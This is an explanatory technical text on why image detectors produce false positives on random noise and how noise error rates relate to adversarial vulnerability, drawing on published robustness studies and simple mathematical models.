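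A detector has less room between "present" and "absent" than a classifier has between two classes. If a series of photographs shows a bird flying away until nobody can see it, the detector has to change from "present" to "absent" at some point, and the photographs just before and after that point are almost identical. A bird that covers 10 by 10 pixels takes up only 0.2% of a 229 by 229 pixel image, but it still counts as present. Sliding a branch in front of the bird or moving the bird out of the frame would produce a similar series.

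Small and faint birds can also violate an assumption in the usual definition of bounded robustness, that the permitted changes never alter the right answer. Suppose the pixels of a grey bird in fog differ from the fog by at most 16 brightness levels. An adversary who may change each pixel by up to 16 levels can erase the bird. The detector is then wrong if it still answers "present", because the image shows only fog, but if it answers "absent", a test that keeps the original label counts that as a mistake. This could hardly happen with the contest's birds, which had to be large and unmistakable.

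Developers can decide that a toy or painted bird does not count as a bird, but they then need to separate paintings from photorealistic renderings, and some pictures fall between the two. In the contest, these pictures would usually have been dropped from the test because the judges disagreed about them.

People testing a detector could adopt the same rules and discard every borderline image. That would restore much of the gap, and the proof above would still hold, since it only requires the detector to be right when the answer is clear. But the detector's users may care a great deal about the discarded images. For example, engineers who want to stop a turbine before a red kite reaches it need to detect the kite while it is still small in the picture.

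### Objections to the comparison

**The two tasks seem much the same against a bounded adversary.** Suppose the testers use only photographs of birds and bicycles, and the adversary may change each pixel slightly. The detector and the two-class classifier then receive the same images and can make the same two kinds of mistake. Adding photographs of chairs and streets gives the detector more varied negatives, but the adversary still can't submit noise images, which lie far outside the permitted changes. The case that detection is harder is strongest for unrestricted adversaries and for any other source of inputs that look nothing like the test photographs.

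**A two-class classifier also gives bad answers on noise.** It might answer "bird" with high confidence, just as a poor detector might report a bird, but nobody counts the classifier's answer as a mistake. One could conclude that detectors are no less robust than two-class classifiers and are only tested more strictly.

This objection is partly true, because robustness always depends on which answers count as wrong. Replacing a bird detector with a bird-or-bicycle classifier would not make it safer, because a camera in a forest would still send it pictures of leaves and rain, and users would have to deal with its answers. But the objection does not make the detector's task easier, because its developers still have to prevent errors that contest entrants can ignore.

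A detector could answer "absent" by default and report a bird only when an image closely resembles the birds it was trained on. It would then classify most images without birds correctly, even without having trained on such images. Similarly, Rowley and colleagues' stricter combinations of networks gave fewer false positives but also found fewer faces.

The drawback is more misses. In the contest, a model could abstain on a strange picture of a bird without penalty, but a detector that answers "absent" for the same picture has made a mistake, and an unrestricted adversary can choose the strangest birds available. Some real attackers want this mistake. Goldwasser and colleagues cite research on people who post explicit images and try to get them past automatic detectors, for instance by covering part of the image with a large coloured rectangle. These people do not care that viewers can see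 the change, as long as the detector answers "absent".

Some users may accept these misses if the detector never gives a false positive. Even this easier version of detection is at least as hard as the contest, provided that developers can achieve it for both objects. Suppose they have a bird detector and a bicycle detector that never give a false positive on a clear image, and that each finds at least 80% of its objects in ordinary photographs. They can combine them as follows:

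- If only the bird detector reports its object, answer "bird".
- If only the bicycle detector reports its object, answer "bicycle".
- Otherwise, abstain.

For a picture of a bird with no bicycle in it, the bicycle detector always answers "absent", so the combined model either answers "bird" or abstains. Likewise, for a picture of a bicycle with no bird in it, the model either answers "bicycle" or abstains. It therefore makes no confident mistakes. It also answers correctly on at least 80% of the ordinary photographs, so it wins the contest. But a model that wins the contest does not necessarily provide the two detectors, because it may give any answer for a picture of a chair.

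### Experiments that come close to a comparison

No one seems to have run the direct experiment, which would train one model to tell birds from bicycles and another to tell birds from everything else, using the same bird photographs and the same kind of network. Researchers would then attack both models, first with small changes to the images and later without restrictions.

The closest work concerns models with many classes. Developers can split a ten-class problem into ten models that each separate one class from the rest, or into 45 models that each separate one pair of classes. *Classic machine learning methods* (2023), a textbook chapter, calls the classes in the paired approach "pure" because that approach never merges several classes into one. A bird detector resembles a one-against-the-rest model, and a bird-or-bicycle classifier resembles one of the paired models.

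In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) tested whether models with fewer possible answers are more robust. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained every model against bounded attacks. One model had two labels, the target class and everything else. Other models split "everything else" into more and more classes, until the last model had all ten. To compare the models fairly, they counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image into or out of the target class. They repeated the experiment 20 times with the classes in different orders.

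Reducing the number of labels from ten to six made little difference, but models with four or two labels were significantly more robust. When the researchers trained on unaltered images and tested without attacks, having more labels helped slightly. They suggest that an airport could therefore train a model to decide only whether an X-ray or similar image contains a dangerous item, not which of hundreds of items it is.

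Qian and colleagues compared different ways to train a model for the same detection task, separating a target class from the same nine other classes. Their result suggests that a developer who wants to know only whether a bird is present should not also make the model name everything else. It does not contradict the claim that detection is harder to make robust, because they did not compare a detector with a model that chooses between two classes. The attacks were also bounded and started from CIFAR-10 photographs, so the "rest" never included noise images or anything else from outside the ten classes.

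Qian and colleagues also combined ten one-against-the-rest models into a single ten-class classifier. With one common network design and one type of bounded attack, this raised accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 63.6%, and with a smaller network from 47.5% to 55.5%. An attack that fooled one of the ten models seldom fooled the others. They also tried combining 45 models, one for each pair of classes, but accuracy on unaltered images dropped sharply. Most of those models have to judge images from neither of their two classes, so the result doesn't show how robust a model for a single pair, such as birds and trucks, would be on images of those two classes.

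## Why detectors fire on random noise

Many networks that can tell birds from branches also detect objects in random noise, often with high confidence, even though the noise looks nothing like those objects. The cause is easiest to see in a detector that only adds up weighted pixel values, because its false-positive rate on noise has an exact formula.

### A linear detector

A linear detector multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset $b$:

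$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

The detector outputs "present" when its score $f(x) \geq 0$. The weights act as a template, since the score is high when an image is bright where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative. Developers usually convert the score to a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, which turns a score of 0 into a probability of one half.

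Suppose that every pixel of a noise image is an independent Gaussian value with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. (Zero stands for mid-grey here, so negative values are dark.) A weighted sum of independent Gaussian values is also Gaussian. Its mean is 0 and its variance is $s^2 \sum_i w_i^2 = s^2\|w\|^2$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector. The score therefore has mean $b$ and standard deviation $s\|w\|$, and the false-positive rate is

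$$P(f(x) \geq 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{s\|w\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below $z$. With $b = -2$ and $\|w\| = 1$, the rates are:

| Noise level $s$ | False positives, threshold 0.5 | False positives, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | about 2 in 100 billion |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 42.1% | 25.5% |

As the noise gets stronger, the offset matters less compared with the weighted sum, and the false positive rate approaches 50%. A stricter threshold works like a more negative offset, so it greatly reduces false positives on weak noise but doesn't change the 50% limit.

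A slight chance resemblance to the template is enough to make the detector fire on noise. With 784 pixels and $s = 1$, a noise image has a length of about 28, so its weighted sum reaches 2 when its correlation with the template is about 0.07. Chance correlations are typically around 0.04, and about one noise image in 44 reaches 0.07. At $s = 10$, a correlation of 0.007 is enough, although no person would see a bird in an image that matches the template so weakly.

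### A unit that responds only near its centre

A radial-basis unit scores an image by its distance from a stored centre $c$:

$$g(x) = e^{-\gamma\|x - c\|^2}.$$

The score is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 in every direction. Suppose such a unit outputs "present" within a distance of 10 from its centre, a plain grey image of 784 pixels. For noise with $s = 1$, the squared distance averages 784 with a standard deviation of about 40, far above the limit of $10^2 = 100$. The unit will practically never fire on this noise, and stronger noise lies even further away.

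A network can add up many such units, each with its own centre $c_l$ and weight $a_l$, plus an offset $b$. If $r$ is the distance from the input to the nearest centre, then

$$|f(x) - b| \leq e^{-\gamma r^2}\sum_l |a_l|,$$

so far from all the centres the score is almost exactly $b$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a similar result for radial-basis classifiers with $K$ classes and no offset. Far from the data, every class gets a probability close to $1/K$. For a single presence output without an offset, the corresponding probability is one half, which is right at the usual threshold. The developers of such a detector therefore need a clearly negative offset. With $b = -4$, for example, the probability of presence far from the data is below 2%.

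Radial-basis units also miss objects, because a photograph of the same bird shifted by a few pixels can lie far from the centre. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a trade-off between linear and radial-basis units. Linear units respond to everything in a certain direction, so they find most objects but respond too strongly to unfamiliar inputs, while radial-basis units make few false reports but generalise poorly. Their radial-basis network had an average confidence of only 60.6% on ordinary digits. They also tried to build deep networks from radial-basis units, but every version that resisted attacks had a high error rate on its training data.

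### Deep networks far from their training data

Many deep networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, t)$ for a weighted sum $t$. Hein and colleagues proved that these networks behave like linear ones when an input is far enough away. For a network with a single presence score $f$, the argument has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region the score is linear, so $f(x) = v \cdot x + a$, where $v$ and $a$ depend on the region.
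2. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The inputs $\alpha x$ move outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that the line cannot leave one and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one of them.
3. From that point on, $f(\alpha x) = \alpha(v \cdot x) + a$. If $v \cdot x$ is positive, the score grows without limit and the probability of presence approaches 1. If it is negative, the probability approaches 0.

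The published theorem is about classifiers with a softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If no region gives two classes identical weights, then for almost every input $x$, the probability of some class approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. A presence output is equivalent to a two-class softmax in which the score for "absent" is always 0, so for a detector the condition becomes that $v$ is not zero.

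The result is less damaging for a detector than for a bird-or-bicycle classifier. Far from all the data, the classifier will be almost certain that it sees a bird or almost certain that it sees a bicycle, and neither is justified. A detector that is almost certain of "absent" is usually right. The theorem does not determine how many directions lead to "present". For a linear detector it is half of them, but developers could build a ReLU network with the score

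$$f(x) = c - \sum_i |x_i|,$$

because $|x_i| = \max(0, x_i) + \max(0, -x_i)$. This score eventually becomes negative in every direction. Ordinary training gives a network no reason to behave like this, since it never tests the network on such distant inputs.

A stricter threshold does not remove the problem in directions where $v \cdot x$ is positive, because the detector still fires at a larger $\alpha$. Hein and colleagues make the same point about two common remedies for classifiers, rescaling the confidences and letting the model decline to answer when its confidence is low.

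#### The limited range of pixel values

The theorem holds only if inputs can be scaled up without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. If each pixel of a noise image is equally likely to take any value in that range, the brightest of 784 pixels will usually be very close to 1. Multiplying the image by even 1.01 will almost certainly push some pixels outside the range. The theorem therefore proves nothing about real images. It also does not directly cover networks whose output is not piecewise linear, such as the transformers behind many newer vision models.

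Hein and colleagues measured how far they had to scale uniform noise before ordinary ReLU networks became 99.9% confident in some class. Across 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers).

The researchers then moved the scaled noise back into the permitted range. The networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, but many of these images no longer looked like ordinary noise. For example, multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and resetting every value above 1 to 1 leaves about 88% of the values at the maximum, so the image is mostly white. The experiment shows that networks can be confidently wrong about meaningless images within the pixel range. To learn how often this happens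 with ordinary noise, researchers have to sample noise images without scaling them.

### Error rates on sampled noise images

Besides the two networks for digits described earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues tested three more networks on noise. They drew each pixel from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and again counted any class probability above one half as an error. They tested the CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 noise images instead of 10,000.

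| Network | Training images | Errors on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network with a softmax | Digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep network with independent presence outputs | Digits | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (no hidden layers) | Digits | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial-basis network | Digits | 0% | none wrong |
| Deep convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

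The results fit the linear explanation well. The linear model failed often despite having no hidden layers, so the problem is not limited to deep networks. The radial-basis network never failed. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models built from linear parts are overwhelmingly likely to get a random input wrong.

The 68% is the share of noise images on which at least one of the ten digit detectors fired, not the false-positive rate of a single detector. The average rate per detector could have been anywhere from 6.8% to 68%. If all ten had fired equally often and independently, each would have had a false-positive rate of about 11%.

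The noise was also unusually strong. Only about 34% of values from this distribution lie between 0 and 1, the range of the digit images, so roughly two thirds of the noise pixels had values that could not occur in a real digit image. The processed CIFAR-10 photographs had a standard deviation of about 0.5, half that of the noise. According to the linear formula, noise this strong should raise the false-positive rate of a detector with a negative offset.

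Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images from random pixels and half by shuffling the pixels of training images. They then blurred every image slightly and stretched its contrast to fill, but not exceed, the normal pixel range. The table gives the average confidence in the top class for ordinarily trained networks. The last column shows the share of noise images that pass a confidence threshold that 95% of the real test images pass.

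| Training images | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | Noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 92.8% |

With a high threshold, the digit network rejected almost all the noise. The two networks trained on varied photographs accepted most of it, because their confidence was often low on real photographs too, and a threshold low enough to accept those photographs also accepts noise.

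Responses to noise can vary even between networks with the same design and training data. Le (2019), in *Robust Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Fuzzy Logic*, trained ten digit networks with different random seeds and gave each 1,000 images of uniform noise within the pixel range. At a 50% confidence threshold, the networks rejected 22% of the noise on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. All ten recognised real digits about equally well, so their accuracy on digits did not indicate how much noise they would reject. A CIFAR-10 network in the same study rejected none of its 1,000 noise images, and its average confidence on them rounded to 1.00.

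#### Changing how the units respond

Le also tested a different design, in which the units' outputs grow more slowly and each unit responds mainly within a bounded region. If unlimited linear growth causes the false positives, this design should reduce them. On digits, the share of noise rejected rose from 22% to 81%, although the share varied even more between seeds. On CIFAR-10, it rose only from 0% to 5%, while average confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.59.

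In *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, Grezes (2023) ran a similar test on digits. An ordinary network gave most random images a confidence above one half. It did the same for digit images with shuffled pixels, which have the same pixel values as real digits, so strange brightness or contrast cannot be the whole explanation.

Grezes then limited each neuron's reach by multiplying its output by a Gaussian factor that shrinks as the neuron's input moves away from a centre. After one more pass through the training digits, the network gave almost every noise image a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten digits, and its accuracy on new digits was still above 97%. However, it confidently classified many images of handwritten letters as digits, so the change did not make it reject everything that isn't a digit.

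Grezes also tested a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution for each weight and makes its prediction from many random draws of the weights. Its confidence was above one half for 6–7% of the random images.

#### A large network with low confidence on noise

Not every ordinary network is confident about noise. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, tested Inception-v4, a classifier with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, on 100 noise images. The class with the highest average probability was "kite" (the bird of prey), but its average was only 0.0836, so the network can have given "kite" a probability of one half or more on at most 16 of the 100 images.

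Even so, a kite detector built from this output could have many false positives at a low threshold. The ecologists who ran MegaDetector used a threshold of 0.01, well below the average score that "kite" received on noise. That average may also be low partly because the softmax divides a total probability of 1 among 1,000 classes. A separate presence output for kites would not share its probability with other classes.

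These networks date from 2014 to 2023, and most are small by current standards. The results differ so much between networks, kinds of noise and thresholds that nobody can safely infer a newer detector's false-positive rate from them, so its developers need to measure it.

### False positives concentrate on a few objects

The error rates above combine all the classes, which hides large differences between them. Of the false positives from Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 49.7% were for frogs, and the rest were for birds, cats, deer or dogs. None were for airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. The network made an error on 93.4% of the noise images, so it reported a frog in about 46% of them.

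Someone who used this network only to look for frogs would get a false positive on nearly half of the noise images, while someone looking for airplanes would get none. Testing the airplane output would give no warning about the frog output. (The airplane output is not safe against an attacker, since a single deliberate change to a noise image was sometimes enough to set it off.)

The most common false detection depends on the network and perhaps on the noise. Of the false positives from Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network, 45.3% were 5s and none were 8s. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) gave one million noise images to another digit network, which classified most of them as 8s. They suggest that this is because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits, but that cannot explain why none of the earlier network's false positives were 8s.

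Borji and Lin also tested several ImageNet networks on a million random patterns. They built the patterns from small wave-like elements combined to follow the statistics of photographs, so the patterns were not pure noise. The patterns were also much smaller than the images the networks had trained on. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet put all million patterns into a single class out of 1,000. DenseNet-201 used only two classes, while ResNet-152 used 436.

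#### Photographs under heavy noise

Adding a lot of noise to real photographs can have a similar effect. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) added uniform random noise to greyscale photographs from 16 categories and showed them to three networks and to people. The strength of the noise is given as its width, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the accuracy at low noise levels and each network's most frequent answer at a higher one.

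| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at width 0.1 | Favourite answer at width 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% | "bottle", 92.32% of images |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% | "bottle", 85.71% of images |
| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% | "dog", 62.50% of images |
| People | 80.50% | 75.13% | no strong favourite |

At a noise width of 0.6 or more, AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified almost every image as "bottle", while people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories. The networks' most frequent categories changed when the researchers degraded the images in other ways, such as by lowering the contrast, and they were not simply the most common categories in the training data.

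Because these images were noisy photographs rather than pure noise, a detector that behaved like AlexNet would produce both false positives and misses. It would report a bottle in almost every image and miss nearly every bird. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks may treat noise as part of the object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. They did not test this explanation.

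#### How one noise source can favour one object

A linear detector shows how such large differences can arise. The earlier formula assumed noise with a mean of 0, but noise made of values between 0 and 1 has a positive mean. If the mean is $\mu$, the false-positive rate becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b + \mu\sum_i w_i}{s\|w\|}\right).$$

This is exact for Gaussian noise and a good approximation for uniform noise when many pixels contribute. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has $\mu = 0.5$ and $s \approx 0.29$. Take two detectors for 784-pixel images, both with $b = -2$ and $\|w\| = 1$. The first has weights that add up to 0, so its average score on noise is $-2$, about seven standard deviations below the threshold, and it practically never fires. The second has weights that add up to 8, which raises its average score to $+2$, so it practically always fires.

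The second detector has more positive weight than negative weight, so it responds to overall brightness as well as to its template. On photographs, the rest of the template may make up for this, and both detectors could be equally accurate. But the noise images all have nearly the same overall brightness, so the second detector gives them all nearly the same high score. Deep networks may do something similar with texture or contrast, which are also nearly the same in every image from one noise source. That would explain why so many networks put almost all noise into one or two classes.

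### Averaging the noise that sets off a detector

Researchers can use false positives on noise to find out what a detector responds to. They feed it many noise images, average those that it calls "present", and subtract the average of those that it calls "absent". The result is a classification image:

$$C = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{"present"}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{"absent"}].$$

For a linear detector and Gaussian noise with mean 0, this recovers the template. To see why, split each noise image into a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to it. The detector's answer depends only on the part along $w$. The other part is independent of the answer and has mean 0, so it averages out. The part along $w$ has a Gaussian length with standard deviation $s$, and the detector fires when that length is at least $-b/\|w\|$. Writing $z = b/(s\|w\|)$ and $\phi$ for the Gaussian density, the average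 image that sets off the detector is

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{"present"}] = s\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The average for "absent" points the opposite way, and subtracting it gives

$$C = s\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)\,(1-\Phi(z))}\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

Every factor multiplying $w$ is positive, so the classification image is the template multiplied by a positive constant. Anyone can compute it from the detector's answers without access to the weights.

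The method requires many images. With $b = -2$, $\|w\| = 1$, $s = 1$ and 784 pixels, the template contributes about 0.085 to a typical pixel in the average of the images that set off the detector. The remaining noise in an average of $N$ images is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ per pixel, so the template and the noise are equally strong at around 140 false positives. At a false-positive rate of 2.3%, collecting that many takes about 6,000 noise images, and a clear picture takes several times more.

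#### Letters and smiles that people saw in noise

Ahumada introduced classification images into the study of human vision in 1996. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) used a related method with unstructured white noise. In one experiment, observers firmly believed they saw the letter S, and in another they believed they saw a smile on a face. From the noise patterns and the observers' answers, the researchers reconstructed pictures of what the observers had apparently been looking for.

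People can therefore also report an object in pure noise, and their false positives reveal something like a template. But people and networks may differ in how they fail and how often. The observers in the study were looking for a particular letter or expression, while the networks above often reported objects in noise with high confidence without being given a particular object to look for.

#### Templates of trained networks

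Borji and Lin computed these averages for the digit network that classified most noise as 8s, which was 99.2% accurate on real digits. People could easily identify the digits 0 to 7 from their average noise images. The averages started to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images. When the researchers fed the averages back into the network, it classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it labeled a 2.

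A template does not have to look like its object, however. The averages for logistic regression, a linear model, did not resemble digits, but they carried more information than the deep network's averages. When Borji and Lin classified real digits by matching them against each set, they got 47.6% right with the linear model's averages and 25.8% with the deep network's, compared with 10% for guessing. A detector may rely on patterns that help it sort real images but mean nothing to a person, and noise can match those patterns by chance.

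Classification images can also reveal a hidden trigger. Borji and Lin added a small H-shaped mark to half of the bird photographs in CIFAR-10 and labelled those photographs as cats. The network they trained on this data behaved normally on clean photographs, so an ordinary test would have missed the trigger, but the area of the mark stood out in the classification images.

The method works less well for complicated objects. The averages for an untampered CIFAR-10 network did not resemble the ten classes. Borji and Lin think this may be because objects in these photographs are less neatly aligned than digits. A single average also cannot represent a detector that responds to several different patterns. Suppose a detector fires equally on a dark bird against a bright sky and on the exact negative of that picture. Each noise image that sets it off has a negative that is just as likely to occur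 and also sets it off, so the two cancel and the average is a uniform grey.

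## What a false-positive rate on noise says about the worst case

Developers can estimate a detector's false-positive rate on noise by running it on many random samples and counting how often it reports an object. Although this rate is an average, it also provides some information about vulnerability to deliberate attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed that if a model makes even occasional mistakes on images with random noise, most of those images lie very close to one the model gets wrong. But a detector that never reports an object in noise during a test may still be easy to attack.

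### From an error rate to a distance

Take a photograph $x_0$ without a bird and a linear detector that correctly answers "absent", so its score $f(x_0)$ is negative. The formula for a linear detector's false positives on noise images also gives the probability that it fires on a copy of this photograph with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$. The score $f(x_0)$ simply replaces the offset $b$:

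$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x_0)}{s\|w\|}\right).$$

An attacker would instead move the image straight along the weight vector $w$, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The shortest change that sets off the detector has length $D = -f(x_0)/\|w\|$, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Combining the two formulas gives $p = \Phi(-D/s)$, or

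$$D = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This distance does not depend on the number of pixels, but the length of the noise does. For an image with $n$ values, the noise has a typical length of $s\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if these run from 0 to 1 and $s = 0.1$, the noise has a length of about 38.8.

| False-positive rate on noisy copies | Distance to the nearest false positive | Noise length divided by this distance |
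|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 303 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 167 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 104 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 82 |
| About $10^{-23}$ | 1.0 | 39 |

A change of length 0.23 is invisible. Spread evenly over the image, it alters each value by about 0.0006, less than a sixth of the step between adjacent levels on a 256-level brightness scale. The distance grows very slowly as the false-positive rate falls. Cutting the rate from 1% to one in a million makes false positives 10,000 times rarer but only doubles the distance.

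### A bound for detectors of any shape

Real detectors are not linear, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in 1974, gives a similar result for all of them. Let $E$ be the set of all false positives, whatever its shape, and suppose that Gaussian noise around an image lands in $E$ with probability $p$. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) states the inequality in a general form. For noise with standard deviation $s$, the share of noise samples that lie within a distance $\eta$ of $E$ is at least

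$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\eta}{s}\right).$$

This equals one half when the expression in brackets is 0, which happens at $\eta = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. So if $p$ is below one half, at least half of the noise samples lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of a false positive. With $s = 0.1$ and $p = 1\%$, at least half of them lie within 0.23, and at least 99% lie within 0.47.

The formula is the same as for the linear detector because, among all regions that the noise lands in with probability $p$, the region on one side of a flat boundary has the fewest noise samples close to it.

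If the original image is plain grey, the samples are noise images, so the bound also covers detectors that detect objects in pure noise. The CIFAR-10 network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested detected a frog in about 46% of noise images with $s = 1$. At least half of such images therefore lie within about 0.1 of one in which the network detects a frog, while the noise itself has a typical length of 55.

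The bound applies to the noisy samples, not to the image at their centre. For example, a detector could answer "absent" for every image within 38.96 of a photograph and "present" for everything further away. About 1% of noisy copies with $s = 0.1$ would lie beyond that radius, and because the length of the noise hardly varies, half of the copies would lie within 0.17 of the boundary. But an attacker who starts from the photograph would have to move it by 38.96. Predicting how close the nearest false positive is to the photograph requires a further assumption, such as a nearly flat boundary.

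### Measurements on trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary formula predicts the distance from an original photograph to the nearest mistake. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest mistake using projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps to increase the model's error while staying within a set distance of the image. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy photographs for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10. Most results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its mistakes were further away than predicted.

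Individual images varied more. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted a mistake at distance 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. (The paper gives an error rate of 0.21% for this image at $s = 0.04$, but a prediction of 0.081 corresponds to 2.1%.) For a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that mistake at distance 0.246, and the attack found it at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, the attack found a mistake at 0.024.

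The researchers also compared five networks with the isoperimetric bound, which does not depend on the shape of the boundary. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD from each copy and took the median distance to a mistake. In all five networks, the median distance was close to the largest the bound allows. To move mistakes much further from noisy images, developers would have to reduce the error rate in noise.

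This makes noise an easy way to check a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, because the defences only made it harder for attacks to follow the gradient. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have given an early warning of their weakness.

One handwritten-digit network was an exception to the general pattern. Adversarial training had made it robust to small changes at each pixel, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with $s = 0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round pixel values to black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

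### How flat the boundaries are

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already studied how much longer a random change must be than the best attack to alter the classifier's output. They built on *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), which distinguished robustness to random changes from robustness to the best attack for linear and quadratic classifiers. With a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions, the ratio of the two lengths is typically about $\sqrt{d}$, as for the weighted sum of pixel values described earlier. They proved that roughly the same holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

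They also considered attackers who can search only a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. These attackers need changes about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest attack. If they control 1% of the dimensions, the factor is 10, compared with nearly 400 for a purely random change to a 224 by 224 colour image. Noise that is mostly random can therefore be dangerous if an attacker chooses a small part of it.

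This formula was tested on four networks, with 1,000 images for each. For subspaces with between a hundredth and all of the dimensions, the average length needed was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. The boundaries also looked nearly flat when plotted, except where boundaries between different classes met. But the measurements left out the case of a single random direction, for which the theorem requires the flattest boundary.

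Other results fit the flat picture less well. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. They attacked each image, then tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large as the successful attack. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found its nearest point, about 3 images in 100,000 would have failed. In the median pair of classes, 40.57% of the attackable test images failed. Either the boundaries curve, or the attack, which searched along one direction, missed closer mistakes. The formula is therefore only a rough guide for an original photograph.

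### Pixel values with a limited range

Gaussian noise can push pixel values below 0 or above 1, and software usually clips these to the nearest limit. The isoperimetric bound still applies, because clipping can be treated as the first step of the detector. If $p$ is the false-positive rate on the clipped images, half of the unclipped samples lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of another input that sets off the detector after clipping. Clipping two images never increases the distance between them, so the bound also holds for the clipped images.

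*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the inequality to uniform noise between 0 and 1 by converting each Gaussian value $z$ to $\Phi(z)$. The slope of $\Phi$ is at most about 0.4, so this conversion multiplies distances by at most about 0.4. Half of all uniform noise images therefore lie within $-0.4\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of a false positive. If the detector fires on 1% of them ($p = 0.01$), that distance is 0.93.

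Image files also round each value to one of 256 levels, which can increase short distances. If a change of length 0.23 is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, rounding typically turns it into a one-level change in about 15% of the values. This increases the length to about 0.6, but the change is still invisible.

### What a test without false positives can show

Suppose a detector produces no false positives in $n$ independent trials. If its true false-positive rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is therefore about $3/n$. After 10,000 trials without a false positive, the rate could still be 0.03%.

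With $s = 0.1$, a rate of 0.03% would put at least half of the noise samples within 0.34 of a false positive. Three million trials without a false positive would lower the limit on the rate to one in a million, which corresponds to a distance of 0.48. Lowering the limit enough to reach a distance of 1 would take about $4 \times 10^{23}$ trials, or more than 12 million years at a billion images per second.

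Even that many trials could not certify the detector, because the bound gives only a maximum distance to the nearest false positive. False positives can be rare in noise and still be close to most noise samples. For example, suppose a detector fires only when the weighted sum $w \cdot (x - x_0)$ is within $10^{-10}$ of 0.01, where $w$ has length 1. With $s = 0.1$, it fires on fewer than one sample in a billion, but half of all samples lie within 0.07 of a false positive. A linear detector with the same false-positive rate would have its nearest false positive about 0.6 from $x_0$. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also describes adversarial examples that exist even when a classifier makes no errors on ordinary test data.

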